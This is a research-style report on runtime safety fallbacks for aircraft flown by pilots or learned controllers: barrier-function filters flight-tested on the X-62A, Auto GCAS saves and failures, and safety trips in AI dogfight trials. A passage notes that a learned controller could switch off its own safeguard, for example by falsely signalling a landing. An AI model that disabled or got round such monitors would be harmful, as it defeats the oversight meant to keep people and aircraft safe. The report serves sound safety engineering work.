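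When nobody can write down h, the filter has to simulate a backup manoeuvre, as a simplex design would. It then applies the barrier condition to points along the simulated path and to its endpoint. This takes more computation than the simplex check, because the filter must also compute how a small change now would shift every later point. To do so, it keeps a table of sensitivities with one row and one column for each variable in the model. With eight variables, it has to update 64 numbers at each step of the simulation.

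### Blending the pilot with the backup

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, avoid both the optimisation and the sensitivities by taking a weighted average. Their system, Guardrails, sends the aircraft

(1 − λ) × the pilot's command + λ × the backup's command.

The blending parameter λ runs from 0, where the pilot has full control, to 1, where the backup does. To set it, Guardrails simulates the backup from the aircraft's current state and finds the smallest safety margin along that path, including the margin by which the path's endpoint lies inside the backup set. It then sets λ = e^(−β × margin), so λ is 1 at zero margin and close to 0 far from any limit. The constant β determines how close to a limit the backup starts to take effect. Guardrails proves that, for its model of the aircraft, this blending keeps the aircraft inside the safe set, because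 the backup has full control at the edge.

Blending doesn't find the smallest possible correction, because λ depends on the vehicle's position and speed and not on what the pilot requests. In the wall example, with h as the margin and β set to 0.1, λ is 0.15 at 50 m and 9 m/s. A request for full acceleration becomes 0.70, and a request to coast becomes gentle braking, although coasting was safe and the optimising filter would have left it unchanged. Hobbs and colleagues mention this kind of interpolation as a remedy for chatter in switching designs, and Guardrails is arguably closer to a softened simplex switch than to active set invariance filtering.

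The backup manoeuvre on the aircraft was a level 180-degree turn, to whichever side made the turn shorter. It takes the aircraft away from a geofence (a map boundary it must not cross) without changing its height, so the same manoeuvre also works for altitude floors and ceilings. The bank angle determines the load on the pilot, which is 2 g in a level turn at 60 degrees of bank and about 3.9 g at 75 degrees. The developers tuned the turn using simulation and pilots' comments on how it felt.

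Guardrails makes its forecast with a simplified model that has eight variables: three orientation angles, north and east position, altitude, roll rate and load factor (the g-force from lift). The model treats the aircraft as a point and leaves out wind. It also leaves out changes in airspeed, because Guardrails did not control speed in these tests.

### The flight tests

The team tested Guardrails on the X-62A VISTA with the Air Force Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base. They flew five flights between 9 and 20 September 2024 and completed all 14 planned test points. They believe this was the first use of barrier-function control on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft. Earlier work had used small quadrotors, one of which was flying at more than 100 km/h and stopped before reaching a geofence.

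In every test a human pilot flew the aircraft, and for much of the time the job was to try to break the limits.

The load factor limits were 0.2 g and 4 g, and the pilot pulled hard on the stick to demand far more than 4 g. Guardrails enforces this limit by capping the command at 4 g, without blending. The commanded load never exceeded the limit, but the measured load did, by fractions of a g, because the aircraft's real response is more complicated than the model's. Singletary and colleagues say that a margin on the command or a better model of the response could remove the excess.

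The altitude floor was 18,700 feet and the ceiling 22,700 feet, and the aircraft started just under 21,000 feet. The pilot tried to climb through the ceiling and later to descend through the floor, but the aircraft crossed neither. λ stayed below 1 throughout, so the pilot never lost control completely, and λ fell quickly towards 0 when the pilot turned away from a limit. While the pilot was pushing against the floor, however, the aircraft bounced gently up and down for up to 50 seconds as λ rose and fell.

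The pilot flew straight at the geofence. About 25 seconds into the test, Guardrails began to bank the aircraft until it was flying parallel to the fence. For about the next 25 seconds, the pilot commanded aggressive rolls towards the fence, but λ was close to 1, so the aircraft hardly responded. The margin, measured as a scaled time to collision with the fence, stayed positive.

Some tests challenged several limits at once. In one, the pilot approached the fence and the floor together, with the nose about five degrees down. Guardrails banked the aircraft to about 60 degrees and commanded between 1 and 3 g, turning it away from the fence and keeping it above the floor. The pilot then took over and ended the test. In another, Guardrails banked the aircraft to 75 degrees while the pilot tried to roll back towards the fence. It returned control when the pilot turned away, then stopped a second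 attempt from the opposite bank. When the pilot demanded a hard pull-up at the floor, Guardrails allowed it but limited the command to 4 g. In the final test, the pilot repeatedly challenged all three kinds of limit over ten minutes. The aircraft stayed within the fence and above the floor, but the load factor again slightly exceeded its limit.

Singletary and colleagues report a 100 per cent success rate, which counts the small overshoots in g as successes. If the test points were random trials, 14 successes would still be compatible with a failure rate as high as about 19 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. They were not random, because the pilots were trying to cause failures. That makes the result more impressive than the count suggests, but only for the conditions they flew in. The floor was thousands of feet above the real ground, and the paper describes the fence as a single straight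 line. A closed area would be harder, since a drone that turns away from one side eventually reaches another. Singletary also runs 3Laws, a company that turns this research into products.

The researchers list several weaknesses in their work. The guardrails began to intervene well before the aircraft reached the floor, which took authority from the pilot earlier than necessary. The researchers chose not to use a steeper blending function, which would have reduced the bouncing but left the pilot with less control near the limit. The aircraft lost speed rapidly in some tests, and they suggest preventing this with extra limits on pitch and angle of attack. They left avoiding other aircraft to future work, so the flights provide no evidence about the 30-metre separation that a drone must keep from its leader. The safety guarantee holds for the simplified model. For the real aircraft, they rely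 on research on drones and legged robots showing that filters built on simple models can work on more complicated machines.

### What the flights show about learned controllers

The flights reported in the paper provide no direct evidence about learned controllers, because a human gave the commands on every one. The X-62A can fly under AI control, and according to the paper's introduction, Guardrails supervises both human pilots and AI-based controllers.

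The case for learned controllers rests on the mathematical proof, which, like the simplex argument, holds whoever or whatever issues the commands. The proof assumes that the desired command doesn't jump suddenly as the aircraft's state changes. Ordinary neural networks with continuous outputs satisfy this, but a controller that picks from a fixed set of manoeuvres may not. The hostile pilot is a reasonable stand-in for a badly behaved network, and in one respect a demanding one, since few networks would aim for the fence on purpose. But a network can change its commands much faster than a human can move a stick, which might make the bouncing worse. With no pilot to satisfy, though, designers could use the steeper blending that the researchers rejected.

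Other work has paired learned controllers with correcting filters, though not on a fighter. *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) combined reinforcement learning with an active set invariance filter and used quadrotors in a caged laboratory to fly the spacecraft's paths. A second filter on each quadrotor protected the laboratory. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* examined the hazards of a hypothetical test, Have Leash, in which barrier-function filters for collision avoidance and geofencing would correct the commands of a network that flies an aircraft into formation.

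The X-62A has since come closer to the missing test. Kohler, in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, describes an April 2026 programme called HAVE HOLIDAYS that put an outside developer's autonomous agent on the aircraft. The programme also tested "enhanced safety rules" to keep autonomous vehicles within limits set by the user. The Air Force's account doesn't explain how the rules work or how they performed, so it isn't evidence for any particular filter.

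### Is a correction harder to check than a switch?

According to Hobbs and colleagues, supporters of the simplex architecture prefer simple switching logic and backup manoeuvres planned in advance because these are easier to verify, while developers of other designs may rely on mathematical proofs. A proof about the equations doesn't cover mistakes in the code, and an optimising filter has more code that could contain them. Its solver must also return an answer in every cycle, on flight computers that may be old and slow. According to *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program*, software for the more advanced filters is especially difficult to write by hand, and the programme's team built a Python framework to help. Guardrails removes the solver and the sensitivities, which addresses part of this objection. It still has to simulate the backup, but so does a simplex design that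 has no stored safe region.

The harder objection to answer is that a filter makes the aircraft less predictable than a switch does. Once a switch has engaged, the aircraft flies a manoeuvre that engineers have tested, and people nearby can learn to recognise it. Under a filter, the aircraft's path depends on what the primary controller commands from moment to moment, so test pilots can't fly every version in advance. The bouncing at the altitude floor came from the pilot and the backup pulling against each other. This was consistent with the safety proof, since the aircraft stayed above the floor, but a designer can't use the proof to predict how large the oscillation will be. Hobbs and colleagues add that people trust an automatic manoeuvre more readily when it is easy to understand and matches their training.

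Singletary and colleagues also object to switching, arguing that it is disruptive and often sacrifices the task, which matters for vehicles that need to work close to their limits. The pilots in their tests could fly along a fence or at the altitude floor for long periods, where a latched switch would have turned them away. ASTM based its first standard for runtime assurance in unmanned aircraft on the simplex architecture, but Hobbs and colleagues report that the second version allows for filters too.

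A designer can use both, as in the graded scheme of Dunlap and colleagues, where a filter is Plan B and a latched switch is Plan C. A filter that simulates a backup already contains the manoeuvre the switch needs. Having the switch as well matters more for a learned controller than for a test pilot. A network that pushes against a geofence for 25 seconds has probably misinterpreted its situation, and a filter that only holds it at the boundary would leave it in control of everything else.

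## How does automatic ground collision avoidance work, and what is its record?

Auto GCAS, the best-documented fallback in military service, predicts when a fighter is about to hit the ground. It leaves the pilot's commands alone until a crash is nearly unavoidable, then replaces them with one fixed pull-up manoeuvre, as a simplex design does. The filter flown on the X-62A instead blends its commands with the pilot's for as long as the pilot pushes against a limit.

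Automatic ground collision avoidance is designed to prevent controlled flight into terrain, which Naval Aviation News (2026) defines as a fully functional aircraft flying unintentionally into the ground. Between 1992 and 2004, the US Air Force had 34 such accidents with F-16s, in which 24 people died, according to DefenceTalk. These crashes account for 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Air Force statistics cited in Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*.

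Some of these pilots lost track of their height while concentrating on a target. Others were flying in cloud and no longer knew which way was up (spatial disorientation). Others turned so hard that blood drained from the brain and they passed out. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025) puts the average blackout at 12 seconds, with another 15 seconds before the pilot recovers. Older systems could only sound an alarm, which cannot help a pilot in that state.

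### One cycle of the calculation

The software runs in the background throughout the flight. It works like the simulation-based switch described earlier. One cycle goes like this:

1. The navigation unit, which combines satellite positioning with motion sensors, supplies the aircraft's position, speed and attitude (where the nose points and how far the wings are banked).
2. The software reads ground heights from a digital map stored on board and builds a profile of the terrain ahead.
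3. Using a model of the aircraft's performance, it predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery began now.
4. It raises the terrain profile by a safety buffer and checks whether the predicted path touches it.
5. If the path touches, the flight control computer takes over, rolls the aircraft upright with its wings level and pulls 5 g.
6. Once the software finds that the aircraft will clear the ground, it returns control to the pilot.

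If the path stays clear, the pilot's commands go through and the pilot notices nothing. The head-up display, a transparent screen in the pilot's line of sight, shows when a recovery starts and ends, and the pilot can interrupt the recovery. The system keeps calculating after it returns control to the pilot, so it can pull up again if the pilot is still unconscious and the nose drops.

The F-16 has only this one manoeuvre, which is enough for a fighter with power to spare. A slower aircraft facing a ridge may have room to turn but not to climb. Hobbs and colleagues note that designs for small drones, cargo aircraft and other less capable types consider three or more manoeuvres. A popular rule for those designs is to wait until only one manoeuvre would still work, then fly it.

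### How late can it act?

Take an aircraft diving at 45 degrees at 250 m/s. In a 5 g pull, roughly 1 g goes to holding up the aircraft's weight and the other 4 g bend its path upwards. The path is then close to an arc of a circle with radius

r = v²/(4g) = 250²/39.2 ≈ 1,590 m.

The height lost between the 45-degree dive and level flight is r × (1 − cos 45°), or about 470 m. This leaves out the time needed to roll upright and build up to 5 g. The aircraft is sinking at 177 m/s, so a recovery 1.5 seconds earlier starts about 265 m higher, at 735 m.

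The 1.5 seconds is the designers' limit on how early the system may act. In this dive, the aircraft hits the ground if the pull-up starts below 470 m, and the system interrupts the pilot too soon if it starts above 735 m. The system has to act between those heights, and any safety buffer narrows that range.

A fixed minimum height would trigger recovery too early in some dives and too late in others. A 30-degree dive at the same speed needs only 213 m to recover, so a 735 m floor would interrupt it about four seconds before recovery became necessary. A 60-degree dive needs almost 800 m, so the same floor would act too late to prevent the crash.

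Real aircraft also need more height than the arc suggests. The U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2021) on an F-16 crash in Michigan cites a flight manual figure of about 2,000 feet lost in a wings-level 7 g pull from a 45-degree dive at 550 knots. The formula gives about 1,300 feet. The difference is presumably in large part because g takes time to build, and the aircraft descends that far in about one second of the dive. An error of one second would use up most of the 1.5-second window, so the on-board simulation has to model the aircraft's response as well as the geometry.

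### Why preventing collisions came last

The developers' requirements were, in order of priority, to do no harm, not interfere, and prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues consider this order critical to the system's acceptance, although it looks backwards for a safety system.

Under "do no harm", the recovery must not injure the pilot, damage the aircraft or leave it uncontrollable. Auto GCAS therefore stays inactive during aerial refuelling, when a sudden pull-up next to a tanker would be disastrous. It also stays inactive when the aircraft is too slow or its wings meet the air at too steep an angle, since a hard pull could then stall it. Auto GCAS must not act if a component it depends on has failed.

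The "do not interfere" principle rules out activation during landing, because an aircraft on final approach is on a collision course with mapped ground. It also lets pilots turn the system off or choose how much protection it provides. The "norm" setting has safety buffers large enough for most flying. The "min" setting shrinks them so that pilots can fly low without constant interruptions, but it provides less protection.

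Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* also states that the system should activate only when necessary to avoid a ground collision. The developers considered an activation free of nuisance if it came after an alert pilot, aware of the danger, would already have pulled up.

In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles, bank angles and g loads, and started an aggressive recovery when they reached the edge of their comfort. After each run they rated the timing, their anxiety, and how precise and aggressive the manoeuvre had been. The researchers measured timing as "time available", which is zero when a recovery would just scrape the ground. From the results they set a criterion of 1.5 seconds, and counted any automatic recovery that began with less time available as nuisance-free.

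The developers were cautious about nuisance activations because pilots might respond by switching the system off. One pilot told psychologists studying the system that a single false pull-up would probably be enough to make pilots do so. By 2022 the Air Force credited Auto GCAS with saving 12 F-16s from a fleet of more than 600 equipped aircraft, or roughly one save for every few hundred aircraft-years of service. If each aircraft made even one false pull-up a year, pilots would see hundreds of them for every crash the system prevented.

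Pilots trusted the system more because they could switch it off and because its roll and pull-up matched their training. Test pilots also trusted it more once they knew it was 98 per cent reliable. Hobbs and colleagues add that people tend to assume at first that a machine is perfect, which is why its early errors damage trust so much.

### The aircraft it saved

The Air Force began retrofitting F-16s with the system in September 2014, and it had saved two pilots within four months, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. In the first save, it pulled an F-16 out of a steep strafing dive a fraction of a second before impact.

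*Fruits of Labor*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, dates the best-known save to 5 May 2016. A student pilot from an allied country was turning over Arizona at nearly 9 g and more than 400 knots when he passed out. The turn became a dive, and the F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed him to recover as the F-16 passed 12,500, 11,000 and 9,000 feet. The student heard neither these calls nor the cockpit voice warnings of "altitude" and then "pull up". At about the time of the third radio call, Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft upright and pulled up, and it recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

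The instructor, O'Sullivan, told Air Combat Command that it was not clear at first whether the student or the system had flown the recovery. The head-up display recording settled the question. According to Lockheed Martin, the student regained consciousness during the pull-up and added more g.

The system made two similar saves in 2020, both of pilots who had passed out over the Nevada Test and Training Range. It took over at about 2,600 feet above the ground in January and about 4,000 feet in July. The Air Force Safety Center told Popular Science that both pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped recover the aircraft.

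Official totals differ because they come from different dates:

| Source | Aircraft | Pilots | Date of count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force Research Laboratory | 10 | 11 | After the July 2020 save |
| Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* | 11 | 12 | Undated |
| Lockheed Martin | 12 F-16s | 13 | Undated |
| US Air Force, reported by The Aviationist | 12 F-16s and 3 F-22s | Not given | 2022 |

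The 2022 figure is the latest dated official count. The F-22 has a single seat, so adding three pilots to Lockheed Martin's 13 would bring the total to 16. The 13 pilots were in 12 F-16s, so one of those aircraft was probably a two-seater.

Each save also rests on a judgement that the pilot would not have recovered unaided. That is easy to defend for an unconscious pilot at 2,600 feet, but less so for a distracted one who might have looked up in time. When the July 2020 activation was first reported, it was not yet clear that the software had prevented a crash. The accident rate from 1992 to 2004 works out at about 2.6 F-16s a year, while the twelve saves in the eight years to 2022 average 1.5 a year, on only part of the fleet. The two periods involved different amounts and kinds of flying, but the claimed number of saves is at least plausible.

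### From the F-16 to other fighters

The F-35 received Auto GCAS in 2019, and its programme office expects the system to prevent more than 26 ground collisions over the life of the fleet. An Air Force Safety Center spokesperson told Popular Science that 98 per cent of the F-35s in the Air Force and Air National Guard had the software. F-16s from the Block 40 production batch onwards also had it. More than 300 older F-16s with analogue flight controls were due to start receiving it in early 2022.

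The US Navy took longer to adopt the system. A House defence bill for fiscal 2019 directed the service to fit it to the Super Hornet, and the programme manager, Captain David Kindley, received orders to pursue it. Kindley told Defense Daily that installing the software was not difficult but testing it might be expensive, "because how do you test that you didn't fly into the ground".

Little then happened for several years. Aviation Week's *Boeing F/A-18 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Makes Strides* (2025) describes the pressure that built up. In October 2024 a Growler, the electronic-warfare version of the Super Hornet, crashed into terrain near Mount Rainier, killing its crew of two. In fiscal 2025 the Navy had its highest accident rate in 11 years. It conceded in budget documents that Auto GCAS could have prevented several fatal F/A-18 accidents over two decades. The Navy asked for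 $18 million and, in November 2025, began looking for a supplier to update the aircraft's map and flight control computers. In 2026 it decided to go ahead, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reports that installation will begin on both types.

The Marine Corps had already pushed for a related system on its older Hornets. It also levels the wings, pulls up and returns control at a safe height. The test programme gives some idea of how to answer Kindley's question, as a large part of the effort went into showing that the system would not activate falsely. One squadron flew 32 flights to see how the system responded to different dives, and another flew 16 over flat desert and mountains to check for false activations. With a further 16 flights, the two squadrons completed 177 test points.

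### The aircraft it did not save

The requirements imply that an equipped F-16 can still crash in several situations. The pilot may have switched the system off, or chosen the smaller buffers and flown into something they no longer covered. The aircraft may be landing, refuelling or flying too slowly for the system to work. A component the system needs may also have failed.

The last of these happened near Osan Air Base in South Korea on 6 May 2023. The U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* describes an F-16C taking off into cloud that extended from 1,400 to 17,000 feet. About 11 seconds after take-off, the aircraft lost part of its electrical power. The failure made the navigation unit's data invalid and disabled Auto GCAS. It also disabled the Pilot Activated Recovery System, which depends on Auto GCAS and lets a disoriented pilot order an automatic recovery by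 pressing a button.

The pilot's main horizon display still responded to the controls, but it was wrong, and no warning appeared. Just over a minute after the power loss, the display jumped 18 degrees in less than a second, in the opposite direction to the pilot's command. The standby instrument gave a different reading. The pilot saw the ground briefly through a gap in the cloud, levelled the wings by eye, then lost sight of the ground again. Two minutes and 41 seconds after take-off, the pilot ejected at 710 feet with minor injuries, and the $29.4 million aircraft crashed in a field. The pilot had not tried the manual recovery, which would not have worked.

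The electrical fault that disoriented the pilot also disabled Auto GCAS, so the aircraft lost its protection when the pilot most needed it. Shutting down met its first requirement, because a system with wrong data about which way is up might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. A later section on faulty sensors covers how designers check the data.

The board could not determine what caused the power loss. The same aircraft had reported an Auto GCAS failure nine days earlier, and mechanics had replaced the batteries in the navigation unit, which then passed its checks. The fault report recurred on the accident flight, but the board found no evidence that the earlier maintenance was relevant.

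Another F-16C from the same wing crashed near Kunsan on 11 December 2023. Seventh Air Force's *Navigation system failure, severe weather, spatial disorientation lead to F-16C crash* attributes the crash to a failure of the navigation unit in bad weather, which took away the pilot's main instruments. Auto GCAS gets its data from that unit, so, judging from the Osan findings, it was probably not working in this crash either.

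The F-16 that crashed in Michigan on 8 December 2020 did not have Auto GCAS. The pilot became disoriented at night in cloud and died without trying to eject. The aircraft had an older function that sounds a warning when there is only just enough height left for a 4 g pull-up. That function measures height with a radar under the fuselage, which no longer points at the ground in a steep, banked dive. The investigators concluded that the pilot would have received no warning.

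Auto GCAS avoids that weakness because its stored map does not depend on where the underside of the aircraft is pointing. It still might not have saved this pilot, because the aircraft's satellite receiver was not tracking and the pilot had restarted the motion sensors in flight and was waiting for them to realign. If they had not realigned when the dive began, a working Auto GCAS might have shut itself off.

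The Air Force Research Laboratory says that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of controlled flights into terrain. That category is meant for fully functional aircraft, so the Osan crash, in which the aircraft had an electrical fault, does not necessarily contradict the figure. But this also means the figure can leave out accidents in which a failure disables the fallback.

### What carries over to a learned controller

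The record supports the central claim of the simplex design, that the backup does not need a sensible primary controller. The recovery worked even when the pilot, who acts as the primary controller, was unconscious, and it did not require the Air Force to prove anything about its pilots.

The Osan crash shows a weakness in that claim. A network that steers a drone and the monitor that guards it may well share a navigation unit. If that unit sends bad data, the network may issue dangerous commands just as the monitor shuts down. The F-16's pilot could still look for a gap in the cloud and eject. A drone with no link to an operator has no such backup unless its designers give the monitor a separate source of data.

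Pilots also recover from their mistakes. The three who passed out in 2016 and 2020 all woke during the pull-up and helped, so the system could safely return control as soon as the path was clear. A network that steered toward a ridge will be unchanged when it regains control, so it may steer toward the ridge again.

Learned controllers may also need the fallback far more often than pilots do. Pilots seldom come close enough to the ground to trigger it, which is why 15 saves took about eight years. A network trained to get the best performance out of an aircraft might fly close to the limit on every mission. The saves are weak evidence of how a fallback would hold up under thousands of activations, because they include only the occasions when it worked.

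The 1.5-second criterion doesn't transfer to a network either, because it comes from the point at which human pilots became uncomfortable. Designers would have to base the margin on how much an unnecessary interruption harms the mission. They might accept more nuisance activations, since a network won't respond by switching the system off, though a commander whose drones keep turning back might lose trust in it and do so.

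The ground is an unusually easy hazard to handle because it stays still and surveyors have measured its height in advance, so the software has to predict the motion of only one aircraft. A drone that must stay 30 metres from its leader also has to predict the leader's motion, and the positions of enemy aircraft can't be mapped in advance. The success of Auto GCAS is therefore good evidence that fallbacks can work against mapped terrain, but much weaker evidence that they can work against anything that moves.

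Even over mapped terrain, a drone's designers would have to replace the pilot's inputs to Auto GCAS. The system must not act during a landing, and the pilot chooses the protection level and can turn the system off. If the learned controller could change any of these settings, it could disable its own safeguard by mistake, for example by signalling that the drone was landing when it was over a mountainside. The designers would need to keep these settings out of the network's control, perhaps by allowing the landing setting only when the drone's position matches a runway on the map.

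## What have fallbacks caught when learned software was flying?

There is no confirmed public case of an automatic fallback stopping a learned controller from breaking a safety limit on a full-size aircraft. Learned controllers have flown a modified fighter in close combat with automatic limits switched on and safety pilots aboard, and officials say the pilots never had to take over. Most of the evidence that fallbacks catch a network's mistakes comes from simulation, where researchers can attack a network, leave it badly trained or switch off its fallback.

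### Air Combat Evolution

Much of the flight evidence comes from Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme that the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began in 2019. ACE uses dogfighting (air combat within visual range) to test software that pilots might come to trust.

The programme started in simulators. In the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest held in August 2020, the winning agent (a program that chooses its own actions) beat an experienced F-16 pilot, partly by ignoring rules that the pilot obeyed. The Aviationist's *AI Flew X-62 VISTA During Simulated Dogfight Against Manned F-16* (2024) describes an agent that went for head-on gun shots at the first pass and benefited from the safety limits that Air Force instructions placed on its opponent. Defense News reports that developers had not yet trained the agents on such rules or on the structural limits that keep a pilot from breaking the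 aircraft. They added the structural limits before the live flights, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*.

AI agents first flew the X-62A in December 2022. Three companies and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) each supplied software, which fought simulated opponents while a safety pilot sat in the aircraft. In DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), the programme manager, Ryan Hefron, reports no major problems but some differences from the simulated results. In *Autonomy for the World*, Shield AI, one of the companies, says pilots found the agent too aggressive when it closed in for a gun shot. They suggested a rule of thumb that tied its closing speed to its distance from the target. Engineers built the rule into the training, and the company says later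 flights were more precise and safer.

In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16 for two weeks, starting with defensive manoeuvres and moving on to nose-to-nose attacks. Officials declined to say who won. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) gives the official figures of 21 test flights, more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software, and passes within 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour. Defense News dates the 21 flights from December 2022 to September 2023, whereas Air & Space Forces Magazine places them all before the dogfights.

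According to Kohler, the safety pilots never used the switch that disconnects the agent during the dogfights. Defense News adds that the two pilots aboard never had to take over. Even if both reports are accurate, 21 flights without a takeover are too few to rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, that pilots would need to take over on as many as 13 per cent of flights. The software also changed constantly, so the flights did not all test the same controller.

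### What protected the aircraft?

The X-62A has its own monitor, in effect a simplex design with a human pilot as the final backup. Engineers proved it in the late 1990s, long before the aircraft carried a neural network. The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, describes a system of "safety trips" that monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft nears one of them, the system disconnects the experimental software, steadies the aircraft and hands control to the safety pilot.

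The Air Force upgraded the X-62A's computers in 2022 but left its safety trips unchanged. Bill Gray, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, called that decision "hugely important" because the school was handing the aircraft to "completely unproven robots". He rated every test as low risk, meaning no more dangerous than normal F-16 flying. According to Calspan, a contractor on the aircraft, the original flight control computer keeps running alongside the test software, and the aircraft can disconnect that software automatically if it detects unsafe commands (*X-62A Completes First Successful VSS Flight*, 2022).

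The clearest benefit in the public record is faster development. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory credits the safety trips with letting a team fly an agent, change it and fly it again within hours without airworthiness problems. Sha designed Simplex for the same purpose. A team that had to certify each new version could hardly have made 100,000 lines of changes in under a year.

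It is harder to establish how much of the safety depended on the humans. Shield AI lists two "knock-it-off" criteria for breaking off a fight, which are descending below 10,000 feet and coming within 1,000 feet of another aircraft. There seems to be no public document showing whether a monitor or people enforced those two limits. The list of 200 limits does not seem to be public either, so it is unclear whether they include distance from another aircraft.

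If 1,200 miles per hour was the closing speed, as seems likely, the aircraft covered 2,000 feet in about 1.1 seconds. A safety pilot could do little about a bad command issued that late. Protection against overstressing the aircraft was probably automatic, but avoiding a collision probably depended more on the agents' training, the rules of the test and the pilots in both aircraft.

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* divides the work this way in its plan for Have Leash, the hypothetical formation test described earlier. Runtime assurance provides the collision avoidance, while a safety pilot watches the aircraft and can take control at any time. The limits include buffer space so that the pilot has time to recover if the test breaks one. Testers would plan every scenario and try it in simulation before flying it.

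The statement that pilots never took over is also ambiguous. A safety trip hands control to the pilot, so if the statement is literally true, no trip fired and the fallback had nothing to catch. But officials may have meant only that pilots never chose to press the switch. Shield AI lists "near-zero safety violations" as a priority, which allows for a few. A published count of safety trips, with the limit that caused each one, would resolve the ambiguity.

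### Later flights on the X-62A

The agents have since taken on harder tasks. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) reports that in a project called Have Remy, Lockheed Martin's agents evaded simulated missile attacks at the limits of the aircraft's flight envelope, over more than 100 test points. Test pilots could again disconnect the agent.

Have Remy also tested algorithms that compare an agent's behaviour in flight with its behaviour in simulation. Such a monitor could detect something unfamiliar before any limit is at risk, which a simplex monitor is not designed to do. Lockheed Martin concluded that agents can be safely monitored and controlled in real time, but the published account includes no results for the algorithms.

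In the HAVE HEAT programme, which ended in April 2026, an agent used live infrared sensor data to intercept a crewed T-38 jet 27 times in eight flights, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*. The agent locked on to the targets itself, whereas humans had done so in the earlier dogfights. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) had faulted the X-62A for lacking real-world sensors, contested environments and opponents that do not cooperate. HAVE HEAT addressed the lack of real-world sensors, but the other two gaps remain.

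None of these reports gives the number of times an automatic fallback intervened. The report on the Guardrails flights describes interventions in detail, but a human was giving the commands.

### TACE, a watchdog for drones

Most small drones cannot carry a safety pilot, so testers need an automatic substitute. APL built one called Testing of Autonomy in Complex Environments (TACE). It sits between the computer that runs the experimental software and the autopilot that flies the drone. It checks the software's commands before they reach the autopilot and sends the drone's position, speed and orientation back to the software.

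TACE's safety module, the Watchdog, runs on the drone. According to a presentation published by the National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA), it alerts the safety officers to unsafe conditions. If the drone breaks a safety boundary, the Watchdog cuts off the experimental software, commands the autopilot directly and brings the drone back to base. Testers can also use TACE to add simulated aircraft to a real flight, so that a drone can manoeuvre against an opponent it cannot hit.

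The Air Force first flight-tested TACE at Edwards on 26–28 February 2019, according to Thuloweit (2019), *Emerging Technologies CTF conducts first autonomous flight test*. The aircraft was a hand-launched drone called the Lynx. SAE International's *Air Force tests fully autonomous UAS control system* reports that TACE sent the drone to a safety area when it approached a virtual border. TACE did intervene in flight, but the testers set this up as a demonstration, and it isn't clear whether a trained network was giving the commands.

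Johns Hopkins APL's *Runtime Safety Assurance for AFWERX Autonomy Prime* describes TACE's role in a later Air Force programme for testing industry's autonomy software. TACE intervenes if the drone violates a predefined constraint. Because it waits for a violation, testers must draw the border well inside the real one. A drone that flies at 20 m/s and needs three seconds to turn away could overshoot the line by up to 60 metres. The Watchdog also depends on the autopilot to carry out its commands, so it can't protect the drone from an autopilot fault.

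### Uncrewed combat aircraft up to December 2026

The US Air Force is now flying the aircraft it needs runtime assurance for. Its Collaborative Combat Aircraft are jet-powered drones that fly alongside crewed fighters and take direction from them. Anduril's version, the YFQ-44A, first flew in October 2025. Losey (2025) notes in *Anduril's drone wingman begins flight tests* that the company stressed the aircraft's semi-autonomous piloting.

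The pace of flight testing has picked up since. Northrop Grumman's YFQ-48A made its first fully autonomous flight in October 2026 (Stassis, 2026, *Northrop Grumman's YFQ-48A CCA completes first fully autonomous flight*), weeks after officials announced plans to have 500 autonomous aircraft in service by 2032. The same month, an F-22 pilot directed an Anduril drone from the cockpit for the first time (Trevithick, 2026, *F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The Cockpit*). In November, Shield AI's Hivemind software flew several Collaborative Combat Aircraft in formation and carried out beyond-visual-range combat tactics (Stassis, 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*). By early December, General Atomics' YFQ-42 had launched an air-to-air missile from its internal bay (Singsit, 2026, *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal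 bay*).

There appears to be no public description of a runtime fallback on any of these aircraft. The Air Force has apparently not published which limits a monitor enforces, what the backup manoeuvre is, what the drone does if it loses its link, or how often a fallback has intervened. It is also unclear how much of the flying is done by trained networks and how much by conventional software. The drones very probably have some automatic limits, and keeping those secret is understandable because an enemy could exploit them.

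The X-62A results apply only partly to these drones, because when the X-62A's safety system trips, a human on board takes the controls. An F-22 pilot can tell a drone where to go but isn't aboard to take over, and may lose contact with it. The Air Force would need a different final backup, and nothing public shows how well one works.

### Attacking a network in simulation

*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes the published simulation closest to the X-62A flights. A network trained by reinforcement learning flew a model of the X-62A built from flight-test data. A filter that corrected the network's commands kept the simulated X-62A away from another aircraft and inside a geofence. The researchers had designed the filter on a simpler model, so the simulation tested whether it still worked with more realistic motion.

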